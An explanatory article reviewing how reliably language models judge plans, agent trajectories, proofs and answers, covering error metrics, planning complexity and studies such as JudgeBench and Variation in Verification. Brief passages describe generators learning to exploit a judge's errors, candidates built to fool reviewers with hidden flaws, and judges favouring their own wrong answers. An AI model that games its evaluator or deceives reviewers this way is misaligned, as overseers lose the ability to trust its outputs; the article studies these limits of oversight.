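# Language models as judges of plans, trajectories and other candidate solutions: how reliable they are

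## What does it mean for a model to judge a plan?

Since about 2023, researchers and companies have used large language models, which are programs that produce text, to assess work, most often the work of other AI systems. The model reads a piece of work together with some instructions and returns a verdict, such as a score or the name of the better of two answers. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human assessors are slow and expensive, and because the rules for a checker, a program that decides correctness by fixed rules, are laborious to write for many tasks and close to impossible to write for an essay.

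Using language models as judges became common in the evaluation of chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with people's, found them close, and proposed using the model in place of human voters. Models now also judge plans, mathematical proofs and the records of software agents, where a verdict can be clearly right or wrong.

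Suppose a planning program has found two routes through a maze of walls for a large truck, and a model must choose the better one. The truck has difficulty with sharp turns and, in heavy traffic, should keep to a straight line where it can. Aghzal, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning*, gave this task to vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, along with pictures of both routes. Path 1 has four turns sharper than 90 degrees, the sharpest being 124 degrees. Path 2 has only one, of 93 degrees, and bends less in total (810 degrees against 843). The two are almost equally long, so Path 2 is the right answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose Path 1, and its explanation was that Path 1 had fewer sharp turns.

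The *generator* is whatever produces solutions, such as the route-finding algorithm in the truck example, a language model or an agent. Each proposed solution is a *candidate*. The *judge* is the language model or vision-language model that scores, accepts or ranks candidates. The *ground truth* is the correct verdict, which for the truck follows from measurements of the two routes. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is what is being judged, C is the accompanying material (such as the description of the truck) and ŷ is the verdict.

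Ground truth can be wrong too. Aghzal and colleagues print the same two routes with a different scenario, in which a firefighting robot should cover as much ground as possible while staying away from the walls. Path 2 is slightly longer and stays farther from the walls, both on average and at its closest point, yet the printed answer is Path 1. This is probably a mistake in the illustration, but a judge that correctly chose Path 2 would be marked wrong.

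When the generator is an agent, the candidate is usually a *trajectory*, the record of what the agent did. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence of browser observations, with the agent's reasoning and action between each observation and the next. In one example, the agent is asked to find a classified ad for a Google Pixel phone and post an offer as a comment. A checker might look for a comment under one particular ad and fail an agent that found a different but equally valid one. Lù and colleagues therefore took their ground truth from human experts. Where two experts marked the same trajectories, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, report a similar figure, 88.4%, for agents that operate phones. In both projects the annotators settled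 their disagreements, roughly one verdict in ten, by discussion.

Some of that difficulty comes from the record. A trajectory may end with the agent reporting that it saved a file, but contain no observation of the file. A judge that reads only x and C cannot tell whether the file was saved. You et al. use the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" for systems that do their own checks before giving a verdict, for example by opening the file, running the code or looking up a source.

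### The forms a judgement takes

Scoring one candidate at a time is the simplest form of judging to describe. The scale can vary, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from 1–3 up to 0–100. An advantage of a short scale is that each mark can have a definite meaning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of mathematical proofs with only three marks: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

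A judge can also just accept or reject a candidate. Choosing a cut-off turns any score into this kind of verdict. One of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested rates a trajectory from 1 to 5, and the cut-off for success is 4. A stricter cut-off rejects more bad candidates but also more good ones.

In a *pairwise comparison* the judge sees two candidates together and names the better one, as in the truck case. Some designs allow ties, and some distinguish a tie between two good candidates from a tie between two bad ones. Comparison helps when the difference is too small to show on a scale. Both routes might earn 7 out of 10 even though one is clearly preferable. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten candidates to 4,950 for a hundred. The verdict is also only relative, so a judge with no tie option has to name a winner even if the truck would get stuck on both routes.

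A judge can mark a plan or proof step by step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that labels each step 1 if it is valid given the steps before it and 0 if it is not, then gives the whole candidate its own label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) contrasts step-by-step judging with judging only the final answer, which gives a single coarse signal for a long chain of reasoning. Marking each step shows where an error is, and can also reveal that a candidate reached the right answer by flawed logic.

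A language model's scores, rankings and pairwise choices can contradict one another, even though scores imply an order and an order implies a winner for each pair. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a judge may give candidate A a 5 and candidate B a 4 and still fail to prefer A in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores for chatbot answers into pairwise verdicts and compared them with GPT-4's direct comparisons. The two matched in 95 to 97% of cases when ties were left out, but in only 70% when ties counted. At least for GPT-4 on these answers, clear preferences were mostly stable across the two methods, but close calls were not.

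Another choice is whether to show the judge a *reference answer*, a known good answer, alongside the candidate. With a reference, much of the judging is comparing the candidate, such as a translation or a final number, with the answer known to be right. Without one, the judge has to rely on the task description and its own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues ran a small test on ten maths questions, judging each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 graded a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the instructions told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, which it had produced beforehand without seeing the candidates, so the model could solve problems that it graded wrongly when the candidates misled it. This remedy works only if the model can solve the problem. Open problems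 have no reference answer, so Shao and colleagues trained their judge to find faults without one.

### What people use the verdicts for

A model's judgments can be used to rank systems. *DashArena* (2026), for example, ranks eight models that build interactive data dashboards by 3,325 pairwise verdicts from a judge model. Judgments can also be used to choose an output. Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs of a problem, had a model judge each one 64 times, and carried forward those with the highest average scores. A third use is to supply a reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a judge's marks from 1 to 5 on five criteria make up nine tenths of the reward, and a checker supplies the rest.

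Judges built for training are often *reward models*, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically being language models that output a single score instead of text. A judge's errors matter in all three uses, but they do the most harm where a generator can learn to exploit them.

### How to count a judge's errors

In an invented example, two judges assess 100 plans, of which 90 are correct and 10 are incorrect. Judge A rejects some of the correct plans and accepts some of the incorrect ones. Judge B accepts every plan.

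| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted | 81 | 90 |
| Correct plans rejected | 9 | 0 |
| Incorrect plans accepted | 3 | 10 |
| Incorrect plans rejected | 7 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | 88% | 90% |
| **True positive rate** | 90% | 100% |
| **True negative rate** | 70% | 0% |
| **Precision** | 96% | 90% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 80% | 50% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, which for Judge A is (81 + 7) / 100, or 88%. The *true positive rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of correct plans that the judge accepts, 81 / 90, or 90%. The *true negative rate*, or specificity, is the share of incorrect plans that the judge rejects, 7 / 10, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of accepted plans that are correct, 81 / 84, or 96%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, (90% + 70%) / 2, or 80%.

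Judge B has the higher accuracy because most of the plans are good, but its verdicts contain no information. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip. The planner's success rate, estimated from Judge B's verdicts, would also be 100%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that if a judge approves every plan, the estimate is 100% whatever the true rate is.

Real judges can come close to Judge B. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This weakness hardly affected their accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such a mix, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while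 one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was the best at rejecting invalid feedback (53.5%) and the worst at accepting valid feedback (83.8%). Its accuracy was therefore only about 82%, lower than that of the judge at 96% and 25%, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 69% against roughly 60%.

The mix of candidates also affects precision. If Judge A kept the same two rates but faced 50 correct and 50 incorrect plans, it would accept 45 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones. Its precision would drop from 96% to 75% and its accuracy from 88% to 80%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing a judge largely because of this stability. Lù and colleagues made precision their main measure because they wanted to pick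 successful trajectories to train on. For that use, accepting a failed trajectory does damage, while rejecting a good one only loses some data.

Pairwise comparisons are simpler to score. One of the two candidates is better, so a judge that guesses at random is right 50% of the time. A judge that always picks the first candidate also gets 50% if the better one comes first half the time. Plain accuracy is a fair measure here, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge, but a judge with 60% accuracy is only 10 percentage points above guessing. If the judge can also declare a tie, a random choice among the three verdicts is right about 33% of the time.

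The study that made judging by language model respectable compared GPT-4 with human judges. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter slightly more often than two human voters agreed with each other (85% versus 81% of the time excluding ties, and 66% versus 63% including them).

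However, this was a favourable case for the judge. GPT-4 had written some of the answers itself and could presumably have matched most of the others, and the standard was human preference, which is less exact than the geometry of a route. The truck is a harder test. Aghzal and colleagues turned to judging because earlier work had found language models to be poor planners, and they wanted to know whether a model that cannot plan well might still be useful for evaluating plans. That hope rests on the common intuition that evaluating is easier than generating. In many of the uses people now have in mind, the candidates come from a specialised algorithm or a stronger model, so the judge may have to rank solutions it could not have produced.

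## Is judging a solution easier than producing one?

Judging a solution is easier than producing one for many tasks, but for some tasks a solution is trivial to produce and impossible to judge.

### Reasons to think that judging is easier

Computer scientists have worked out how hard planning is in STRIPS, a 1971 formalism that influenced many later planning languages. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change some of the facts. For a robot fetching a parcel from a locked room, the action "unlock the door" might have the precondition that the robot holds the key and the effect that the door is unlocked. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

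Checking whether a plan is valid takes a single pass through it. The checker tests the first action's preconditions against the starting state, applies its effects, does the same for each later action, and then compares the last state with the goal. A plan of 50 actions with four preconditions each requires 200 precondition tests. Finding a plan can take far more work, because 30 facts allow over a billion states and every further fact doubles the number. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a fast method for solving them, and most computer scientists believe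 there is none.

A single pass is only quick if the plan is fairly short. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number. But if a problem has a plan of polynomial length, meaning that the length grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, a checker can verify that plan in polynomial time, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. Problems whose solutions can be checked this quickly make up the class NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture, still unproved, that some of these problems have no quick method of solution.

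People, too, find it easier to recognize a name in a list than to recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, suggest that this gap is wider for language models because of how they work. A verdict is often a single choice, such as true or false, while an answer is a sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that a model writes one after another), any of which can be wrong. If a model got each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruined the answer, it would answer correctly only 37% of the time.

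Judging may also be easier for a statistical reason, because learning the boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of their members. A judge could reject many bad truck routes by looking for sharp turns, while a generator has to know how to build a whole route. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao proves that in one formal setting, if learning to classify examples is hard, then learning to generate them is hard too. However, whether judging is easier depends on what the judge has to learn. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor cites a 1994 result in which learning to produce samples from a distribution was feasible, but learning to calculate the probability of a given sample was not. Naor also found distributions for which the opposite holds.

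Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, extended the claim well beyond formal problems. Leike, then at OpenAI, hoped that people could hand much of AI safety research to AI systems and concentrate on evaluating the results. Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. The most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, review committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

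Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. The reviewers are also mostly researchers who write such papers themselves. The example is good evidence that judging takes less effort than producing for people who can do both, but a weak planner that judges plans is poor at producing them. The football spectators are a closer comparison because most of them couldn't play at that level either, although the scoreboard helps them judge.

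Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples where judging a solution is easier than producing one and others where it is not. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Proposing a diet takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei also points out that people can make judging easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a maths problem, and a good set of tests saves reading the code. In such cases a simple checker is often enough, so they give little reason to use a language model as the judge.

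Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In the ideal task, people agree on what a good solution is, and verification is fast, works on many solutions at once, tracks true quality closely and makes it easy to rank solutions to the same problem. A language model can judge many solutions at once, and quickly, but it is much less certain that its verdicts track true quality closely.

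### Tasks where judging is harder

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has objected that the intuition that judging is easier comes from a selected set of problems. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP implies only that judging can be easier than producing for problems where judging is already easy. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops qualifies, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts.

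The generator has an advantage here because it can choose an easy case, while the judge has to assess whatever it receives. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes the same point about grammars, where it is easy to produce some grammatical sentence and harder to analyse a given one. But if the sentence has to express a particular meaning in a particular form, producing it can be at least as hard as analysing one.

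The number of correct answers also affects whether judging is easier than producing, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can judge a candidate by comparing the two, so judging cannot be much harder than producing. With more correct answers, producing one gets easier, but the judge still has to distinguish exactly which candidates are correct. Planning problems often have many valid plans, so a generator can stick to simple ones while a judge may have to assess strange ones.

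One reply to Wentworth is that a judge can reject a candidate and ask for another, or for more evidence. Someone who wants a program that halts, and receives one they can't understand, can ask for a simpler program or for a proof. This seems right for a person supervising an assistant, but it works less well for a judge that has to pick a winner in a pairwise comparison.

Asking again also helps less if the generator is optimized to produce whatever the judge will accept. A reader commenting on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that selecting research for looking promising to a reviewer also favours research that fools the reviewer. Leike accepts part of this, saying that candidates an adversary has built to deceive may be much harder to judge, and that if code is unsafe to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

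### Valid plans and best plans

Judging can also be hard within planning. A judge can establish that a plan works by going through it once, but to establish that it is the shortest, the judge has to rule out every shorter plan. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan of at most k steps exists is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding whether any plan exists.

Judging whether a plan is the shortest is somewhat easier if the plan is already written out. Any shorter plan would also be quick to check, so the question of whether one exists is in NP. But judging is still as hard as looking for a plan of that length. We can add a detour to any planning problem, a chain of 12 new actions in which each action is possible only after the one before and the last one achieves the goal. The detour is a valid 12-step plan, and it is the shortest exactly when the original problem has no plan of 11 steps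 or fewer. So a judge that could always recognise a shortest plan could also determine whether the original problem has a plan of 11 steps or fewer.

In the blocks world, a classic test problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, a valid plan is always easy to find. The arm can put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. But finding the best plan, the shortest one, is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

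### What a ranking requires

A judge can rank two plans without knowing the best possible plan. If f measures quality, the judge needs only the sign of f(a) − f(b) to pick the better of plans a and b. For the truck in the previous section, the judge could measure the turns on both routes and compare them, without considering any other route through the maze.

Some errors also cancel out. If the judge's estimates of f(a) and f(b) are off by e(a) and e(b), it still picks the better candidate whenever

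|e(a) − e(b)| < |f(a) − f(b)|.

The two truck routes bend by 810 and 843 degrees in total. A judge that overestimated both totals by 100 degrees would still put them in the right order, but one that overestimated only the smaller total, by 40 degrees, would get the order wrong.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* argues formally that picking the correct answer from several is strictly easier than verifying a single answer. A judge that can verify answers can also pick the correct one by testing each option in turn, but being able to pick from a list doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell whether a single answer is correct.

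However, it is not always easy to tell which of two candidates is better. Suppose the judge has to pick which of two half-finished plans is closer to the goal. A judge that always got this right could plan by comparing the states that the available actions lead to, moving to the one closest to the goal, and repeating. In this case comparing is about as hard as planning. The difficulty depends on whether the judge can measure the quality in question on the candidate itself, like the length of a finished route, or has to work out what could still happen.

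### A judge that cannot produce

A language model can learn to judge answers without also learning to produce them, even though producing text is what it does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved this for a type of judge that seems especially likely to need both abilities.

An *implicit reward model* scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for a reference model, usually the model before training. The score is

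r(x, y) = β [ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)],

where β is a positive constant. Raising the score of a correct answer means making the model more likely to write it. One might therefore expect a good judge of this kind to have to be a good generator.

Write A(x) for the set of correct answers to x, and suppose that every correct answer must score at least δ more than every incorrect one, where δ is positive. The theorem is that r can satisfy this even if, for every question,

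π(A(x)|x) ≤ π_ref(A(x)|x) · e^(δ/β).

The model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a fixed factor. That factor can be small, because any positive δ gives a perfect ranking. With δ = β ln 2, for example, the factor is 2, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer would end with at most a two-in-a-billion chance.

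The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β), leaving the incorrect answers unchanged, and dividing everything by a number Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Correct answers then score δ − β ln Z(x) and incorrect ones −β ln Z(x), a difference of exactly δ. Since Z(x) is greater than 1, no correct answer becomes more likely by more than a factor of e^(δ/β).

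This construction uses the set of correct answers, so it proves that such a judge exists but not that training would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is easy, but no fast method is known for finding one in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, as an implicit reward model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one correct and one incorrect trip. On 200 new networks, it scored the correct trip higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a conventional reward model, which has a separate output for the score. The researchers also had the implicit reward model write one trip for each network, and none were correct, even for the networks it had trained on.

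Telling the two trips apart may have been fairly easy. In networks like these, a trip that visits the points in random order would use about six nonexistent connections on average, and a judge needs to notice only one to reject it. An incorrect trip with a single missing connection would be a harder test. Still, a model that could not produce a single correct solution judged almost all of the pairs correctly.

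The same researchers found that implicit reward models can fail when replies are reworded. They trained four small models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The implicit reward models were right every time on the original replies but only about 2% of the time on reworded ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Conventional reward models trained on the same data were right every time.

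### Facts, computations and taste

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges solutions to a task and how well it produces them. Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers have used the term for at least three things. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A computational gap arises in problems like planning, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it. An aesthetic gap is why a reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and there is no objective standard for measuring it.

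For their own experiments on factual gaps, they made up 150 facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating them. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they learned to state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced some answers with new ones, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

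Large commercial models show the same kind of gap. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, could often judge an answer that it could not have supplied. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right only 50% of the time, but it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time, a balanced accuracy of 84%.

This is encouraging for judges of factual answers, but it is weak evidence about judges of plans. A model may be able to recognise a fact it only faintly remembers, but to judge a new plan it has to work something out, such as what state each action leads to or how sharply a route turns.

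The computational asymmetry means that the task has a judging method that takes little computation, but a given model may not use it. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) draws this distinction for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a restricted class of transformers can in principle check a STRIPS plan, but in some cases standard transformers trained on this task fail when the plans get longer. Likewise, a few lines of code could count the sharp turns on the two truck routes, but GPT-4o got the comparison wrong.

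## Can a model judge answers to problems it cannot solve?

A model is usually much worse at judging other answers to problems it fails to solve than to problems it solves, although it often still does better than chance. Researchers have tested this by having a model both answer a set of questions and judge other answers to them. Showing the model a correct reference answer when it judges removes most of the difference.

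### Judges that got the question wrong

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers. One is about the 2023 expense for a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April 2023, with $3,000 paid at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. Accounting rules spread the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, which makes $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. A judge that did not know this rule might well accept $3,000, the amount paid in 2023.

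The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' chatbot test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise comparisons, each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer in both orders.

The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement with the human verdict for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If both verdicts were equally common and there were no ties, a kappa of 0.30 would mean the judge agreed with the human 65% of the time, and 0.78 would mean 89%. The table gives the pairwise results for the strongest judge, GPT-4o, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

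| Judge | Reference shown | Kappa on questions the judge answered correctly | Kappa on questions it answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Its own answer | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | An expert's answer | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, all five judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly. Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, dropped from 0.67 to −0.08, slightly below chance.

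Self-preference, rather than missing knowledge, may explain part of this drop. The judges had also written some of the answers, so a judge that had failed a question could be judging its own wrong answer. Judges were more lenient towards their own wrong answers than towards other models'.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger difference, but much of it comes from the measure used. In the study, 11 judges marked single answers from three weaker models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is high when most candidates are correct and the judge accepts most of them. If 80% of candidates were correct on the questions a judge can answer, and 20% on the rest, a judge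 that accepted everything would also score 89% and 33%.

Lin and colleagues recognised this problem. All 11 judges accepted too many answers, and on MMLU-Pro the share that Mistral Large 2 accepted was 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. They therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once the linear influence of a third is removed. Let G be 1 if the judge answers a question correctly and 0 otherwise, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the candidate is correct. Writing r for an ordinary correlation, the partial correlation is

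r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)] / √([1 − r(G,A)²][1 − r(J,A)²]).

Lin and colleagues report 33 values, of which 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge answers is largely independent of its ability to answer.

This seems too strong. A judge that accepts nearly every correct answer, whether or not it could solve the question, leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. The pairwise results of Krumdick and colleagues are better evidence, because a judge cannot score well on pairwise comparisons by accepting everything, and the drop was still large.

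A model that can answer a question correctly may still judge other answers to it poorly. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging incorrect candidate answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

### What a reference answer changes

Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had failed. With expert answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker judge, did at least as well in the pairwise comparisons as GPT-4o without them. It was also clearly better at marking single answers, with kappas of 0.54 and 0.56 against GPT-4o's 0.46 and 0.16.

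The reference can come from a model, but it has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with an expert's. A slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one: kappa fell to 0.21 when the researchers edited the expert's answer to contain an error, but was 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question.

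Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had supplied for the older chatbot test and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helps only when that answer is right. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o's pairwise judging improved from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. Lin and colleagues found much the same on MMLU-Pro, where a model's own answers improved its judging only if the model got more than about half of the questions right. The method also raised their partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, as one would expect, because comparing a candidate with the judge's own answer makes the verdict depend on whether that answer is correct.

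Judges do not always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and even strong judges often failed to grade by them. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges overruled a wrong reference and graded the candidate correctly. But a judge that is confidently wrong about a question may also overrule a correct reference, so references may help least on those questions.

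Model judges can also do badly on professional exams. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. A language model's grading also differed substantially from the human examiners'. This is only one exam, but it covers specialist material on which a judge may not know the answer.

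### Answering and judging the same questions

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared models' ability to judge answers with their ability to solve the same problems, using 350 questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each judge then saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. GPT-4o wrote both, so the judge could not use differences in style between models to tell which was correct. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

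| Model | Questions answered correctly | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The two columns are close, and the models that answered best also judged best. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* likewise found that judging an answer without a reference answer was nearly as hard for models as answering the question.

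The percentages are not directly comparable because the chance of guessing correctly differs between the two tasks. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, a guess is right 10% of the time. A judge that saw each pair in both orders and flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders 25% of the time. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself, so it could be right about half the time without understanding either answer. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of guessing. GPT-4o's 56.6% is well above coin flipping, but not far above what a consistent preference for some irrelevant feature could produce.

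For all four models, judging answers was easier than solving the problems in maths but harder in programming. GPT-4o picked the correct maths answer in 75% of pairs but solved only 59% of the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but picked the correct program in only 64% of pairs. This may be because a mistake in a calculation is visible on the page, while a bug may only show when the program runs on an unusual input. The test has only 56 maths pairs and 42 programming pairs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

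Judges had the most trouble with questions at the edge of their own ability. Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs in the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. The new pairs were built from questions that Claude sometimes got wrong, so it is not surprising that it had trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones. GPT-4o was weaker than Claude on the original questions but judged Claude's pairs more accurately (53.9%).

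### Harder problems and stronger generators

A judge's verdict depends not only on whether it can solve the problem, but also on how difficult the problem is and how strong the generator is. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Variation in Verification*, which reports the most thorough of these experiments. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge. The test set had 2,347 problems in maths, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about written passages. None of the judges had a reference answer.

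Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Its solving ability on problem x, written p_G(x), is the share of those attempts that were correct. The difficulty of the problem is the average of this share over all 15 models,

d(x) = (1/15) Σ p_G(x),

so a high value of d means an easy problem. The judges then marked up to eight of each generator's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

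Judges were more likely to reject correct answers when the problem was hard. In all three domains, the true positive rate (the share of correct answers accepted) rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest. The true negative rate (the share of incorrect answers rejected) had no consistent relationship with difficulty.

In all three domains, nearly all the judges caught a smaller share of errors as the generators got stronger, while accepting slightly more of the correct answers. As a judge of maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the decline does not simply reflect strong generators failing on different problems.

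Two things could distort the exact figures. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. Mistakes in the answer keys would also affect strong generators most. A strong model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong could actually be correct. Neither explanation seems large enough to account for a drop from 68% to 17%, and a shared developer cannot explain why judges from other developers show the same pattern.

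Using an existing model to judge a new and better one is a problem that statistical correction can only partly solve. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

Across all problems together, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was close to a straight line. When Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, the straight line remained only for those of medium difficulty:

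- On hard maths problems (d between 0.2 and 0.3), Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.
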